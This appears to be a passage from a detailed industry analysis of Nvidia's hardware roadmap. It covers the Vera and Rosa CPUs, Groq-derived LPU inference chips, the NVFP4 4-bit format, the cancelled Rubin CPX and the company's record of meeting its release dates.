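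Vera has 88 Olympus cores, which Nvidia says are its first fully custom data center cores. Grace used cores licensed from Arm. Nvidia says an Olympus core does 50 percent more work per clock cycle than a Grace core. An Olympus core can decode ten instructions per cycle, and it predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start later instructions early.

Each core runs two threads, for a total of 176. In ordinary multithreading, two threads compete for the same parts of the core and can slow each other down. Vera divides more of those parts between the threads, according to NVIDIA's technical description. All 88 cores are on one die and share 164 MB of cache. Memory supplies up to 1.2 terabytes per second, or about 14 gigabytes per second for each core.

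Nvidia reports that Vera has 1.8 times the per-core performance of x86 chips, the type that Intel and AMD make, under full load. The AI search company Perplexity tested Vera on a real job, copying a code repository and running its tests, and finished about 1.5 times as fast as on x86. Nvidia published both results in a post that didn't name the x86 chips.

AMD disagrees with Nvidia about how to measure CPU performance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage* reported that Vera did extremely well in some single-threaded tests by the website Phoronix. AMD answered that a 100-kilowatt rack of its hardware would deliver 3.3 times Vera's performance. Both claims could be true, because AMD sells server CPUs with more than twice as many cores as Vera. Operators might prefer AMD's chips for running the most agents per kilowatt, and Vera when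 users are waiting for results.

Adiletta and colleagues tested the single-thread argument on a desktop Intel chip. They recorded a model's responses on 39 coding tasks and replayed them so that every run did the same work. Giving one agent four cores instead of one made it at most 5 percent faster. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made it 15 percent faster, and with eight agents running at once the gain was 34 percent.

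Fast cores mattered more than extra cores, but these are small gains for a clock 2.2 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, only about a quarter of CPU-side time shrank with the clock for a single agent, and a little under half for eight agents. The rest probably includes waits for storage, downloads and timers, which no CPU core can shorten. So a faster core could help real agents much less than its benchmark scores suggest.

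Extra cores help when the work can run in parallel or the CPU is overloaded. Adiletta and colleagues cite a test in which a question-answering agent became 13 times faster with eight cores instead of two. Four times as many cores wouldn't normally produce such a large speedup, so the two cores were probably overloaded.

### Racks with only CPUs

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, can need thousands of sandboxes at once. Nvidia sells a rack of up to 256 Vera CPUs for this. According to Nvidia, the rack supports more than 22,500 sandboxes, which works out to one per core. An NVL72 rack has 36 Vera CPUs with a total of 3,168 cores, or 44 per GPU, and those cores also manage the GPUs. One CPU rack has as many cores as seven GPU racks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceXAI received the first Vera systems.

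The 192-CPU rack announced in November is for scientific programs that don't run on GPUs, such as some weather and climate models. DKRZ, the German climate computing center, has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer.

It's hard to tell how large the market is for CPUs sold separately. Nvidia's chief financial officer forecast nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue this year, but Nvidia later clarified that this includes the CPUs inside its GPU systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU*.

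### What Nvidia has disclosed about Rosa

Nvidia named Rosa after Rosalind Franklin, according to its March blog. The outlets that name the physicist Rosalyn Sussman Yalow instead may have been misled by Huang's words on stage, which Tom's Hardware transcribed as "short for Rosalyn".

The first technical details about Rosa came on 7 July 2026, in a blog post titled *AI Innovators Adopt NVIDIA Vera*. The post is mostly about Vera and has only one short paragraph on Rosa. Rosa will use a new core called Rigel, based on the Arm v9.2 instruction set. Nvidia promises that Rigel will perform better than the Olympus core in the same silicon area, thanks to better instruction delivery, a larger level-2 cache and more efficient memory handling.

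Olympus already uses Arm v9.2, so existing programs should run on Rigel unchanged. Each core has its own level-2 cache, a small, fast memory for data that the core would otherwise have to fetch from the slower shared cache or main memory. In a profiling run by Adiletta and colleagues, cache delays may have held up the processor in 18 percent of clock cycles, compared with 6 percent for limited memory bandwidth. A larger level-2 cache could therefore help agents, although the run didn't show which level of cache caused the delays.

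Most of the specification is still missing. The comparison below combines Nvidia's figures with those in Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA's Next-Gen Rosa CPU To Feature Rigel "Arm v9.2" Cores*:

| | Grace | Vera | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| On sale | 2023 | 2026 | planned for 2028 |
| Core | Arm Neoverse V2 | Nvidia Olympus | Nvidia Rigel |
| Cores | 72 | 88 | undisclosed |
| Threads | 72 | 176 | undisclosed |
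| Link to the GPU | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | undisclosed |

Nvidia also hasn't given Rosa's clock speed, cache sizes, power draw, memory or manufacturing process, or quantified the improvement per core.

If a Rigel core is as large as an Olympus core, adding many more cores would require a larger die or several dies. Nvidia criticizes rivals for splitting their CPUs into several dies, because data then takes longer to cross the chip. The core count therefore seems unlikely to be far above 88, unless Nvidia decides to use several dies.

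The server version of Rosa could well move from Vera's LPDDR5X memory to its successor, LPDDR6, but Nvidia hasn't announced this. The best evidence is Nvidia's PC roadmap, which also moves from Vera to Rosa and adds support for LPDDR6, according to Sohail in *RTX Spark To Jumpstart New Lineup*.

The reports about Rosa's manufacturing process come from the supply chain. Mujtaba (2026) wrote on 9 July in *NVIDIA Rosa CPUs Reportedly Utilize TSMC's 2nm or A16* that Nvidia was considering TSMC's 2-nanometer family or A16, and was more interested in A16, which suppliers also expect for Feynman. But the passage quoted from Taiwan's Commercial Times only relays speculation by industry insiders. TechNews' *台積電 2 奈米再添 AI 大客戶？* (2026) presented the same claim as a market rumor. A denser process would at least explain how Nvidia can fit a larger cache into the same area.

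### Whether the CPU development cycle has halved

Tom's Hardware inferred from the March roadmap that Nvidia had cut its CPU development cycle from four years to two, probably by adding a design team. Nvidia hasn't said this itself.

Measured by release dates, the change is smaller. Grace went on sale in 2023 and Vera three years later, in 2026, and Rosa should follow two years after Vera. The four-year figure may count from 2022, when Nvidia presented Grace in detail.

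A company can also release chips more often without developing each one faster. Two teams that each need four years can release a CPU every two years if they start two years apart. Nvidia may be doing this, if Tom's Hardware is right about the additional team. The time from first public mention to sale hasn't shrunk either. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia outlines roadmap including Rubin GPU platform, new Arm-based CPU Vera*, Huang presented Vera in June 2024. That was about two years before it shipped, and he introduced Rosa about two years before its planned release.

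Grace is also a poor starting point for the comparison, because Nvidia didn't design its cores. Olympus was a much larger project. Rigel has the same instruction set and area as Olympus, and these few details suggest that it is a revision of Olympus, which would take less time than a new design.

Nvidia reports that it is using Vera to design its next CPUs and GPUs, and that some of the programs that check a design for errors run up to 1.5 times as fast on it. Engineers spend years on such checks, so faster programs can shorten the design work. However, the figure covers only selected workloads, and Rosa's design was presumably well advanced before Vera was available.

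A two-year interval is plausible, but Nvidia has not yet achieved it. If Rosa were delayed to 2029, the gap would be three years, the same as between Grace and Vera.

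## Groq LPUs, NVFP4 and NVLink: the inference chips on the roadmap

Outside of tool calls, an agent spends most of its time waiting for the model to write the next command. Nvidia added the LPU to its roadmap to shorten that wait. The chip comes from Groq, which former Google engineer Jonathan Ross founded in 2016.

In December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive license to its technology. Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia paid $20 billion and hired most of the team. They think buying Groq outright would probably have failed an antitrust review. Former Groq engineers are now suing Groq's board, alleging that the deal gave Nvidia the LPU and its designers while the board kept billions from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers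 sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*).

The LP30, the first LPU Nvidia sells, is Groq's third generation, and Nvidia had no part in designing it. The first generation dates from 2020, and the second never went on sale because its chip-to-chip links couldn't reach their advertised speed. Samsung makes the LP30 on a 4-nanometer process. The chip has no HBM and needs no advanced packaging, so Nvidia can produce it without using its supply of TSMC wafers or HBM.

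### How an LPU works

An LPU keeps a model's weights in SRAM, on the same die as the circuits that do the arithmetic, so it doesn't have to fetch them from HBM for every token. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* lists the LP30 with 500 MB of SRAM and a bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second, nearly eight times that of a Rubin GPU's HBM. But the Rubin GPU has 576 times as much memory. An SRAM cell typically needs six transistors to store a bit, while a cell of DRAM, the memory used in HBM, needs one transistor and a capacitor.

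The LPU also has no caches and no circuits to decide the order of work while a program runs. The compiler, the software that translates a model into instructions for the chip, plans every step beforehand. Data crosses the chip one hop per clock cycle, in vectors of 320 values. If a multiplier is ten hops from the memory, a vector arrives exactly ten cycles after it leaves, and the compiler schedules the multiplication for that cycle. On a GPU, a memory request can take longer than usual when it has to wait behind others. GPUs hide such delays by switching to other work, but they have little other work when only a few users are waiting.

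The schedule also covers the connections between chips. Each LP30 has 96 links of 112 gigabits per second. The compiler sets which link each vector takes and when it leaves, so the chips can send data without requesting access or attaching an address. The chips' separate clocks drift apart, and the links and periodic software synchronization correct for the drift.

Any large model has to be spread over many LPUs. The compiler can give each group of chips a few layers, so that a token passes from group to group as on an assembly line, or it can split each layer over many chips that work on the token together. An LP30 needs 3.3 microseconds to read its entire SRAM. If 256 chips with full SRAM did this one after another, a pass through the model would take 0.85 milliseconds, which would limit a single user to about 1,170 tokens per second. If they all read at once, this would take only 3.3 microseconds,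 but the chips would have to combine their results at every layer.

### The LPX rack compared with a Vera Rubin rack

Nvidia sells 256 LP30 chips as a rack called Groq 3 LPX. The table compares The Next Platform's figures for it with Nvidia's current specification for the Vera Rubin NVL72:

| | LPX | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 128 GB of SRAM | 20.7 TB of HBM4 |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 40 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
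| 8-bit arithmetic | 315 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| Bandwidth between chips | 640 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| Time to read the whole memory once | 3.2 microseconds | 15 milliseconds |

The LPX rack has 29 times the GPU rack's memory bandwidth but less than a hundredth of its capacity. A model with 100 billion 8-bit weights takes up 100 GB and fits in either rack. By the formula *B* ÷ *W*, one user could receive at most 400,000 tokens per second from the LPX rack and 14,000 from the GPU rack.

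Real speeds are much lower. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested an LPX system in one of Nvidia's data centers with Gemma 4 31B, an open model that uses all 31 billion of its weights for every token. Nvidia reports a median of 3,431 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context. At one byte per weight, the formula gives a limit of 1.3 million. Of the 0.29 milliseconds the system took per token, reading the weights accounts for less than a thousandth of a millisecond if all the chips read at once. The rest must be mostly communication, arithmetic and reading the KV cache.

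Even so, 3,431 tokens per second is more than five times the ceiling for a single Rubin GPU with the same 8-bit model. The longer cache needed for 10,000 tokens of context slowed the system only slightly, to 3,382 tokens per second. The test doesn't show how LPUs perform with frontier models, which are far larger. Nvidia's published figures for a model with two trillion weights are projections.

The LPX rack is much weaker when it serves many people at once. An LP30 performs 1.2 petaflops while reading 150 terabytes per second, or eight operations per byte. Each 8-bit weight takes one byte and needs two operations per token, so a batch of four users keeps the arithmetic circuits fully busy. The same calculation for a Rubin GPU gives a batch of about 450 users. Patel and colleagues add that the weights fill most of the SRAM and leave little room for users' KV caches. They conclude that LPUs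 on their own are too expensive for serving tokens at scale, but that some customers will pay a large premium for the speed.

On 24 August, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the LPX rack was in full production, with the cloud company Nebius as its first adopter and Groq among the next. Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents* also lists CoreWeave and SpaceXAI as early customers.

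### How GPUs and LPUs share a request

Nvidia recommends using LPX racks alongside GPU racks. Every layer of a transformer, the usual design for a language model, has an attention part and a feed-forward part (FFN). Attention relates the current token to all the earlier ones, so it has to read the KV cache, which grows with the conversation. The FFN processes each token separately with fixed weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts make up the FFN.

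Most of a model's weights are in the FFN. StorageReview calculated that it makes up between 95 and 99 percent of the size of several popular open models. In DeepSeek's R1, for example, it has 669 billion weights. Nvidia's main proposal therefore leaves attention on the GPUs, which have room for the KV caches, and moves the FFN to the LPUs:

1. The GPUs run prefill on the user's input and build the KV cache.
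2. For each new token, the GPUs compute the attention part of the first layer.
3. They send the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the LPUs that hold the chosen experts.
4. The LPUs apply the FFN weights and send their results back.
5. The GPUs and LPUs repeat this for every remaining layer, and the model produces a token.

Operators can alternate batches of users to keep both kinds of chip busy. This raises total output, but each token still requires the same number of transfers between chips.

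NVIDIA describes two alternatives. In one, the GPUs handle prefill and pass the KV cache to the LPUs, which do all the decoding. This requires only one transfer per turn, but the weights and the cache both have to fit in the LPX system. In the other, the LPUs run a small draft model for speculative decoding, and the GPUs check the tokens it generates. A draft model can fit in one rack even when the main model would need dozens.

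NVIDIA claims the combined system delivers up to 35 times the output per megawatt of a Blackwell NVL72 rack. The claim applies to mixture-of-experts models with trillions of weights, 400,000 tokens of context and 400 tokens per second for each user. Part of the gain comes from the newer GPUs, as NVIDIA claims up to ten times Blackwell's output per watt for Vera Rubin alone. If both factors applied to the same workload, the LPUs would multiply output per watt by another 3.5.

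### The NVFP4 format

The LP30 supports number formats down to 8 bits. The LP35, due in 2027, adds NVFP4, the 4-bit format that Nvidia's GPUs already use.

Four bits allow only 16 patterns. NVFP4 uses one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so the possible values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative. To represent other numbers, the format multiplies these values by scales. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit floating-point scale, and the whole tensor (a large table of numbers, such as one layer's weights) shares a 32-bit scale. The tensor scale moves all the numbers into a range that the 8-bit scales can cover.

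A block therefore takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 bits per value. The tensor scale adds almost nothing because millions of values share it. With the scales included, the 200-billion-weight model from the earlier examples takes 112.5 GB instead of 100 GB, which lowers its ceiling on one Rubin GPU from 192 to about 170 tokens per second.

Suppose a block contains the six numbers below and ten zeros, and the tensor scale is 1. The largest number, 1.7, should map to 6, the largest 4-bit value. That requires a scale of 1.7 ÷ 6 = 0.2833, and the nearest number the 8-bit scale format can store is 0.28125. The chip divides each number by the scale and rounds to the nearest 4-bit value. To recover the number, it multiplies by the scale. The last column shows the result with MXFP4, an older industry format whose scales must be powers of two. Its scale here is 0.5.

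| Original | Divided by 0.28125 | Stored 4-bit value | Recovered (NVFP4) | Recovered (MXFP4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 6.04 | 6 | 1.69 | 1.5 |
| −0.9 | −3.20 | −3 | −0.84 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| −0.3 | −1.07 | −1 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

NVFP4 preserves the largest number almost exactly but rounds the smallest to zero. MXFP4 happens to do better on 0.5, but its total squared error is about four times as large. MXFP4 also uses blocks of 32 values, so one extreme value makes the scale too coarse for 31 others, instead of 15 in NVFP4.

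### Accuracy after training in NVFP4

Training is a harder test of the format than inference because rounding errors can build up over trillions of tokens. Nvidia's study trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with the same model trained in 8 bits:

| Test | 8-bit training | NVFP4 training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
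| Mathematics, average | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Coding, average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, was less than 1 percent higher with NVFP4 for most of the training run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher at the end. Nvidia's researchers suspect that noise in the tests explains the lower coding scores, but the scores were lower on both coding tests.

Training failed when every linear layer used NVFP4, so the researchers kept 16 percent of those layers in a 16-bit format for the run. They also kept attention and the master copy of the weights at higher precision, and used several techniques to control rounding errors. One mixes extreme values into their neighbors before rounding, so that a single number doesn't determine the whole block's scale. Another rounds gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights) up or down at random.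 A scaled gradient of 0.71 becomes 1 in 42 percent of cases and 0.5 in the rest, so the errors cancel out on average.

Later work has narrowed the gap. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 340 million to 7 billion weights. Nvidia's recipe left the loss 0.94 percent above that of 16-bit training, and an improved version reduced the difference to 0.59 percent. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), a comparison of recipes from October, covers medium-sized models and leaves larger production runs for future work. The published evidence is therefore good for models of up to about 12 billion weights but limited for frontier models.

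LPUs only run finished models, so inference accuracy matters more for them. Nvidia's study doesn't measure this, because all its tests ran in 16 bits, even those of the model trained in NVFP4. Some open models provide indirect evidence that 4-bit weights are good enough. StorageReview's list includes OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B in MXFP4 and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, in a 4-bit integer format, so their developers evidently accept whatever accuracy is lost.

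### What the LP35 gains

A trillion weights take up 1 TB in an 8-bit format. An LPX rack has 128 GB of SRAM, so a system of LP30 chips needs eight racks to hold the weights. In NVFP4, the same weights take up 0.56 TB and fit in five racks.

This assumes that the LP35 has as much SRAM as the LP30. Nvidia hasn't said so, but Patel and colleagues expect the chip to be a minor refresh on the same Samsung process, with few changes apart from NVFP4.

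A customer who buys five racks instead of eight mainly saves money. Bandwidth falls from 320 to 200 petabytes per second, so the formula's limit for a model that uses every weight rises only slightly, from 320,000 to 356,000 passes per second. Keeping eight racks raises the limit to 569,000, but the real speed would probably rise much less, judging by how far the Gemma test fell short of its limit. The more reliable benefit is fitting a larger model into the same number of racks.

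### NVLink on the LP40

Nvidia has disclosed little about the LP40, planned for 2028. The table separates its own statements from Patel and colleagues' reporting:

| | LP30 (2026) | LP35 (2027) | LP40 (2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by Nvidia | 500 MB of SRAM, 8-bit formats | adds NVFP4 | adds NVLink |
| Reported by Patel and colleagues | Samsung 4-nanometer process | same process | TSMC 3-nanometer process, stacked DRAM |

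Today, LPUs communicate with one another over Groq's own links but with GPUs over Ethernet. According to Patel and colleagues, an LPU sends data to an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, which converts it to Ethernet and sends it through a Spectrum-X switch to the GPUs. A direct NVLink connection would remove the conversion, and a Rubin GPU has almost seven times as much bandwidth on NVLink as on the scale-out network.

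For a single user, NVLink's shorter delay would matter more than its bandwidth. R1 has 61 layers, so each pass through the model takes 122 trips between GPUs and LPUs. At 1,000 passes per second, each trip and its share of the computing must fit in about 8 microseconds. One token's data for one layer is 7,168 numbers, or 14 kilobytes in a 16-bit format, which a 400-gigabit link can send in 0.3 microseconds. If NVLink saved two microseconds per trip, which is only an assumption, a pass would take 0.76 milliseconds instead of 1, and the speed would rise by about a third.

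The LP40 might not connect to GPUs this way. ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA* pointed out that NVLink might replace only Groq's links between LPUs. Tom's Hardware expects NVLink to integrate the LPUs with Nvidia's GPUs, and The Next Platform expects the LP40 to share memory with Feynman and Rosa.

Putting GPUs and LPUs in the same NVLink network would require switches with free ports, but in the Kyber rack that Patel and colleagues describe, the 144 GPUs use every lane. Replacing Groq's links with NVLink could make the timing less predictable. Nvidia argues that ordinary networks, which settle conflicts between messages as they occur, can't guarantee when data will arrive. Nvidia would have to make NVLink follow the compiler's schedule, or keep something like Groq's links between the LPUs and use NVLink only for the GPUs.

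### Why Rubin CPX left the roadmap

Before the Groq deal, Nvidia's planned specialized inference chip was Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill. Arithmetic matters more than memory bandwidth in prefill, so the chip didn't need expensive HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* described it as having 128 GB of GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards, with a bandwidth of about 2 terabytes per second. Using GDDR7 instead of HBM cut the cost per gigabyte by more than half.

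After the March keynote, StorageReview wrote that the CPX rack had apparently evolved into the LPX rack. The two do different jobs, though, because LPUs speed up decode. Nvidia representatives told reporters who asked about the CPX that the company was concentrating on using LPUs for decode, according to ServeTheHome. Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said the company had postponed the CPX but not dropped the idea, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs*. The article suggested that the CPX could return with Feynman.

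Memory may have been another reason. Digital Today cited industry sources who considered GDDR7 too slow and too small even for prefill, and mentioned unstable supply. A Rubin GPU can also do prefill, so a separate chip is worthwhile only if it is much cheaper.

Reports since then conflict. Around the start of September, 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* relayed analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's claim that Nvidia had restarted the project. The new version would have 168 GB of HBM4, nearly the computing power of a normal Rubin GPU and its own racks, with production starting in the first quarter of 2027. But on 17 November, HardverFokusz's *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed at SC26, a supercomputing conference, that the CPX was cancelled.

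HardverFokusz's report is later and attributes the news to Nvidia, while Kuo's is based on supply-chain research. However, HardverFokusz is a small outlet, and its short article is about the CPX as originally announced. That version, with GDDR7, has almost certainly been cancelled, but Nvidia could still release something like Kuo's version under another name.

### SRAM chips with larger models and longer contexts

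One argument against SRAM-based chips is that they hold little data, and newer manufacturing processes barely increase their capacity. A model with 10 trillion weights in NVFP4 fits easily in one Vera Rubin rack but would need 44 LPX racks. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* doubted that an LPX rack's 128 GB was enough even for current uses, but suggested that models with 70 billion weights might suffice for writing code.

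Mixture-of-experts models also make poor use of such expensive memory. R1 uses 9 of its 257 experts in each layer for each token, so about 96 percent of the SRAM that holds experts is idle when the system serves a single user. Serving more users at once would use more of the experts, but the LPU has little spare compute for them.

Longer contexts are less of a problem for the LPUs if the GPUs handle attention. The FFN weights are the same size with a million tokens of context as with a thousand, so longer conversations don't require more LPX racks. But attention then limits the speed. One Rubin GPU takes 0.52 milliseconds to read a 10 GB KV cache, which caps the user at about 1,900 tokens per second however fast the LPUs are. Spreading the cache over several GPUs raises the cap. Keeping it in the LPUs' SRAM would avoid the cap, but the caches from a dozen such conversations would fill an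 LPX rack and leave no room for the model.

Patel and colleagues, by contrast, argue that moving the experts to LPUs frees HBM for KV caches. The GPUs can then serve more users at once, so each expert receives more tokens and the hardware does more useful work. This advantage grows as developers divide their models into more experts.

Anthropic charges six times its normal rate for a faster version of its service, according to StorageReview, so some customers pay a large premium for speed. However, Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* describes the economics of LPX, the range of suitable models and the use of the hardware as unproven at production scale. An LPX system seems best suited to small and medium models, and to expensive services that run a few very popular large ones.

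The DRAM that Nvidia reportedly plans to stack on the LP40 could change this. Patel and colleagues expect it to be only slightly slower than SRAM. A rack of 256 chips would need 2.2 GB of memory per chip to hold a trillion weights in NVFP4, between four and five times as much as an LP30 has.

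## The release schedule and how well it has held

Nvidia releases a new GPU architecture about every two years and an enlarged version, now called "Ultra", in between. Hopper arrived in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026, and Feynman is due in 2028. Blackwell Ultra came out in 2025, and Rubin Ultra is planned for 2027. An Ultra chip has more memory or more silicon but keeps the same architecture, so most of the design work and software carries over. The Next Platform also expects a Feynman Ultra, though Huang didn't mention one in March.

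According to The Next Platform, Nvidia published roadmaps readily between 2012 and 2017, then mostly kept them private until the AI boom. Customers now need years of notice, partly because they have to design data centers around the racks. A Blackwell rack draws about 120 kilowatts, while Huang put Kyber at 600, and Kyber also uses a different supply voltage.

### Four roadmaps compared

The first of the new roadmaps appeared in a financial presentation in October 2023 and introduced the yearly rhythm. Nvidia has updated it three times since, and the plans now run to 2028:

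| Published | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | H200, B100 | X100 | – | – | – |
| June 2024 | Blackwell | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin, Vera | Rubin Ultra | – |
| March 2025 | – | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin, Vera | Rubin Ultra in Kyber | Feynman, Vera |
| March 2026 | – | – | Rubin, Vera, LP30 | Rubin Ultra, LP35 | Feynman, Rosa, LP40 |

The X100 was more likely a placeholder for whatever came after Blackwell, because the B in B100 already stood for Blackwell, though The Next Platform identifies the X100 itself with Blackwell. In the end, Nvidia used an enlarged Blackwell for 2025 and scheduled the next architecture, Rubin, for 2026.

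Since June 2024 no GPU has moved to a different year on Nvidia's official roadmap. The products around the GPUs have changed much more. Nvidia announced and dropped Rubin CPX between two of these roadmaps, and the Groq chips came from outside the company. In March 2025 Nvidia still planned to use the Vera CPU with Feynman, according to GIXtools' *Nvidia details its GPU, CPU, and system roadmap*, a repost of a Network World article.

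### Promised and actual dates

A calendar year is an easy target, because a few shipments in December are enough to meet it. Nvidia's more specific promises, made at launches and on earnings calls, are a better test:

| GPU | Promised | First shipments | Volume sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | third quarter of 2022 | by October 2022 | quarter ending January 2023, when it outsold its predecessor |
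| Blackwell | production shipments by July 2024 | late 2024 | $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025; racks in volume by spring 2025 |
| Blackwell Ultra | second half of 2025 | July 2025 | quarter ending October 2025, when it made up about two thirds of Blackwell revenue |
| Rubin | second half of 2026 | August 2026 | about $20 billion in the quarter ending October 2026 |

Blackwell is the only one of the four GPUs that clearly missed its date. Huang told investors in May 2024 that production shipments would begin that quarter. In August, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed one of the chip's masks because too few chips were usable. SemiAnalysis traced the fault to warping of the new two-die package, the same problem reported for the four-die Rubin Ultra. Huang later said that Nvidia was fully to blame and that it had been bringing seven new chips into production at once.

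Press reports that winter described overheating, leaks and faulty connections between GPUs in the racks, and some cloud companies reportedly cut their orders. Blackwell was the first generation with 72 GPUs in a liquid-cooled rack, so Nvidia and its suppliers had little experience with the design. In late May 2025, Nvidia said the largest cloud companies were each installing nearly 1,000 racks a week. That was about six months after the first racks shipped, and close to a year after the date Huang originally gave for production shipments.

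### Late chips, late racks and reduced specifications

A late chip does the most damage because the only substitute is the previous generation. In 2024 customers kept buying Hopper, so Nvidia's revenue did not fall, but those customers had to wait for Blackwell, the better chip.

When only the rack is late, Nvidia can still sell the chips in another enclosure. Such delays have been more common than the GPU dates suggest. Even Hopper had a similar problem. Nvidia promised its own eight-GPU server for the same quarter as the chip, but the server needed an Intel processor that didn't go on sale until January 2023. If the reports about Kyber are right, the Rubin Ultra chip will arrive on time in 2027, but its intended rack will be a year late.

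Reduced specifications are easy to miss because the launch date holds. Rubin's memory and NVLink are both slower than Nvidia stated in early 2026, but the comparison looks different against the original promise of March 2025:

| Vera Rubin | Promised in March 2025 | Specification in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic per rack | 3.6 exaflops | 3.6 exaflops |
| 8-bit arithmetic per rack | 1.2 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops |
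| Memory per GPU | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 13 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per rack | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |

Nvidia raised its memory bandwidth target to 22 terabytes per second and then missed it, but buyers still get almost 50 percent more bandwidth than the company first announced. Only NVLink is worse than originally planned. The reported change to a two-die Rubin Ultra would be far more serious, because it would halve the package's computing power without changing its name or release year.

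### Vera Rubin's first months

Vera Rubin is the best evidence that Nvidia has learned from Blackwell. In June, suppliers dismissed doubts about the new systems and correctly predicted that business would pick up from the third quarter (Lee, 2026, *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*). Nvidia delivered the first Vera CPUs that month, and by 21 July Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle (郑, 2026, *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业*). The first racks sold for revenue shipped in August (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*), so the July machines were presumably early units. CoreWeave offered the system to its cloud customers by 1 October (Patrizio, 2026, *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*).

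Nvidia uses the word "production" loosely. It began increasing output of the components in the spring, and Huang told shareholders in June that Vera Rubin was in full production, but paying customers didn't get their first racks until about two months later.

The largest cloud companies also put Vera Rubin to work faster, in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. One reason may be the redesigned compute tray. 郑 relays Nvidia's claim that the tray has no internal cables, hoses or fans and takes one minute to assemble instead of several hours. Another may be that the rack is a revised version of Oberon, which data centers already knew how to install.

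Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), matching the amount implied by Nvidia's August forecast. Nvidia calls this the fastest product ramp in its history, but gave no shipment count or average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The claim holds in dollars, since Blackwell brought in $11 billion in its first quarter. But Blackwell started with a larger share of data center revenue, 31 percent compared with Vera Rubin's 19 percent, when the company was a third as large.

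### What Nvidia said in November

Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026 over personal conduct, and chief financial officer Colette Kress took over on an interim basis. Five days later, NVIDIA published its quarterly results with a statement from Kress that "our roadmap is on track". According to Kerravala's account of the earnings call, Rubin Ultra is still planned for 2027 and Feynman for 2028.

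"On track" is about as vague as "intact" was in July. Both terms would arguably still apply if Rubin Ultra shipped with two dies, in Oberon racks, in December 2027.

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported that month in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*. An absence of less than two weeks can't have moved a 2028 release date by much. Before the return, Kerravala had argued that the yearly schedule depends on thousands of engineers and on supply plans made years earlier, and that the open question was who would choose the company's direction. The strong quarter ended before Huang left, so it is no evidence either way.

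### Prospects for Feynman in 2028

Nvidia has been most punctual when it changed least. The table sets the main new technologies in each generation against the result:

| Generation | New in the GPU package | New in the rack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | HBM3 memory | little | chip roughly on time, Nvidia's own server late |
| Blackwell | two dies | 72 GPUs, liquid cooling, copper cabling | chip and rack both late |
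| Blackwell Ultra | more memory | little | on time |
| Rubin | HBM4 memory | new trays in the same frame | on time, with slower NVLink |
| Rubin Ultra | four dies, HBM4E memory | Kyber and its midplane | reportedly cut to two dies, rack reportedly late |
| Feynman | stacked dies, custom HBM, probably the A16 process | optical NVLink, Rosa, LP40 | due in 2028 |

Blackwell Ultra was easy to deliver because Nvidia made it a drop-in replacement for Blackwell, with the same dimensions and electrical connections. Feynman will probably be harder because it has more new technologies than any generation before it. Nvidia also planned to fix problems with the Kyber rack during Rubin Ultra's release in 2027, before Feynman arrived. If Kyber slips to 2028, the rack and Feynman will launch only months apart.

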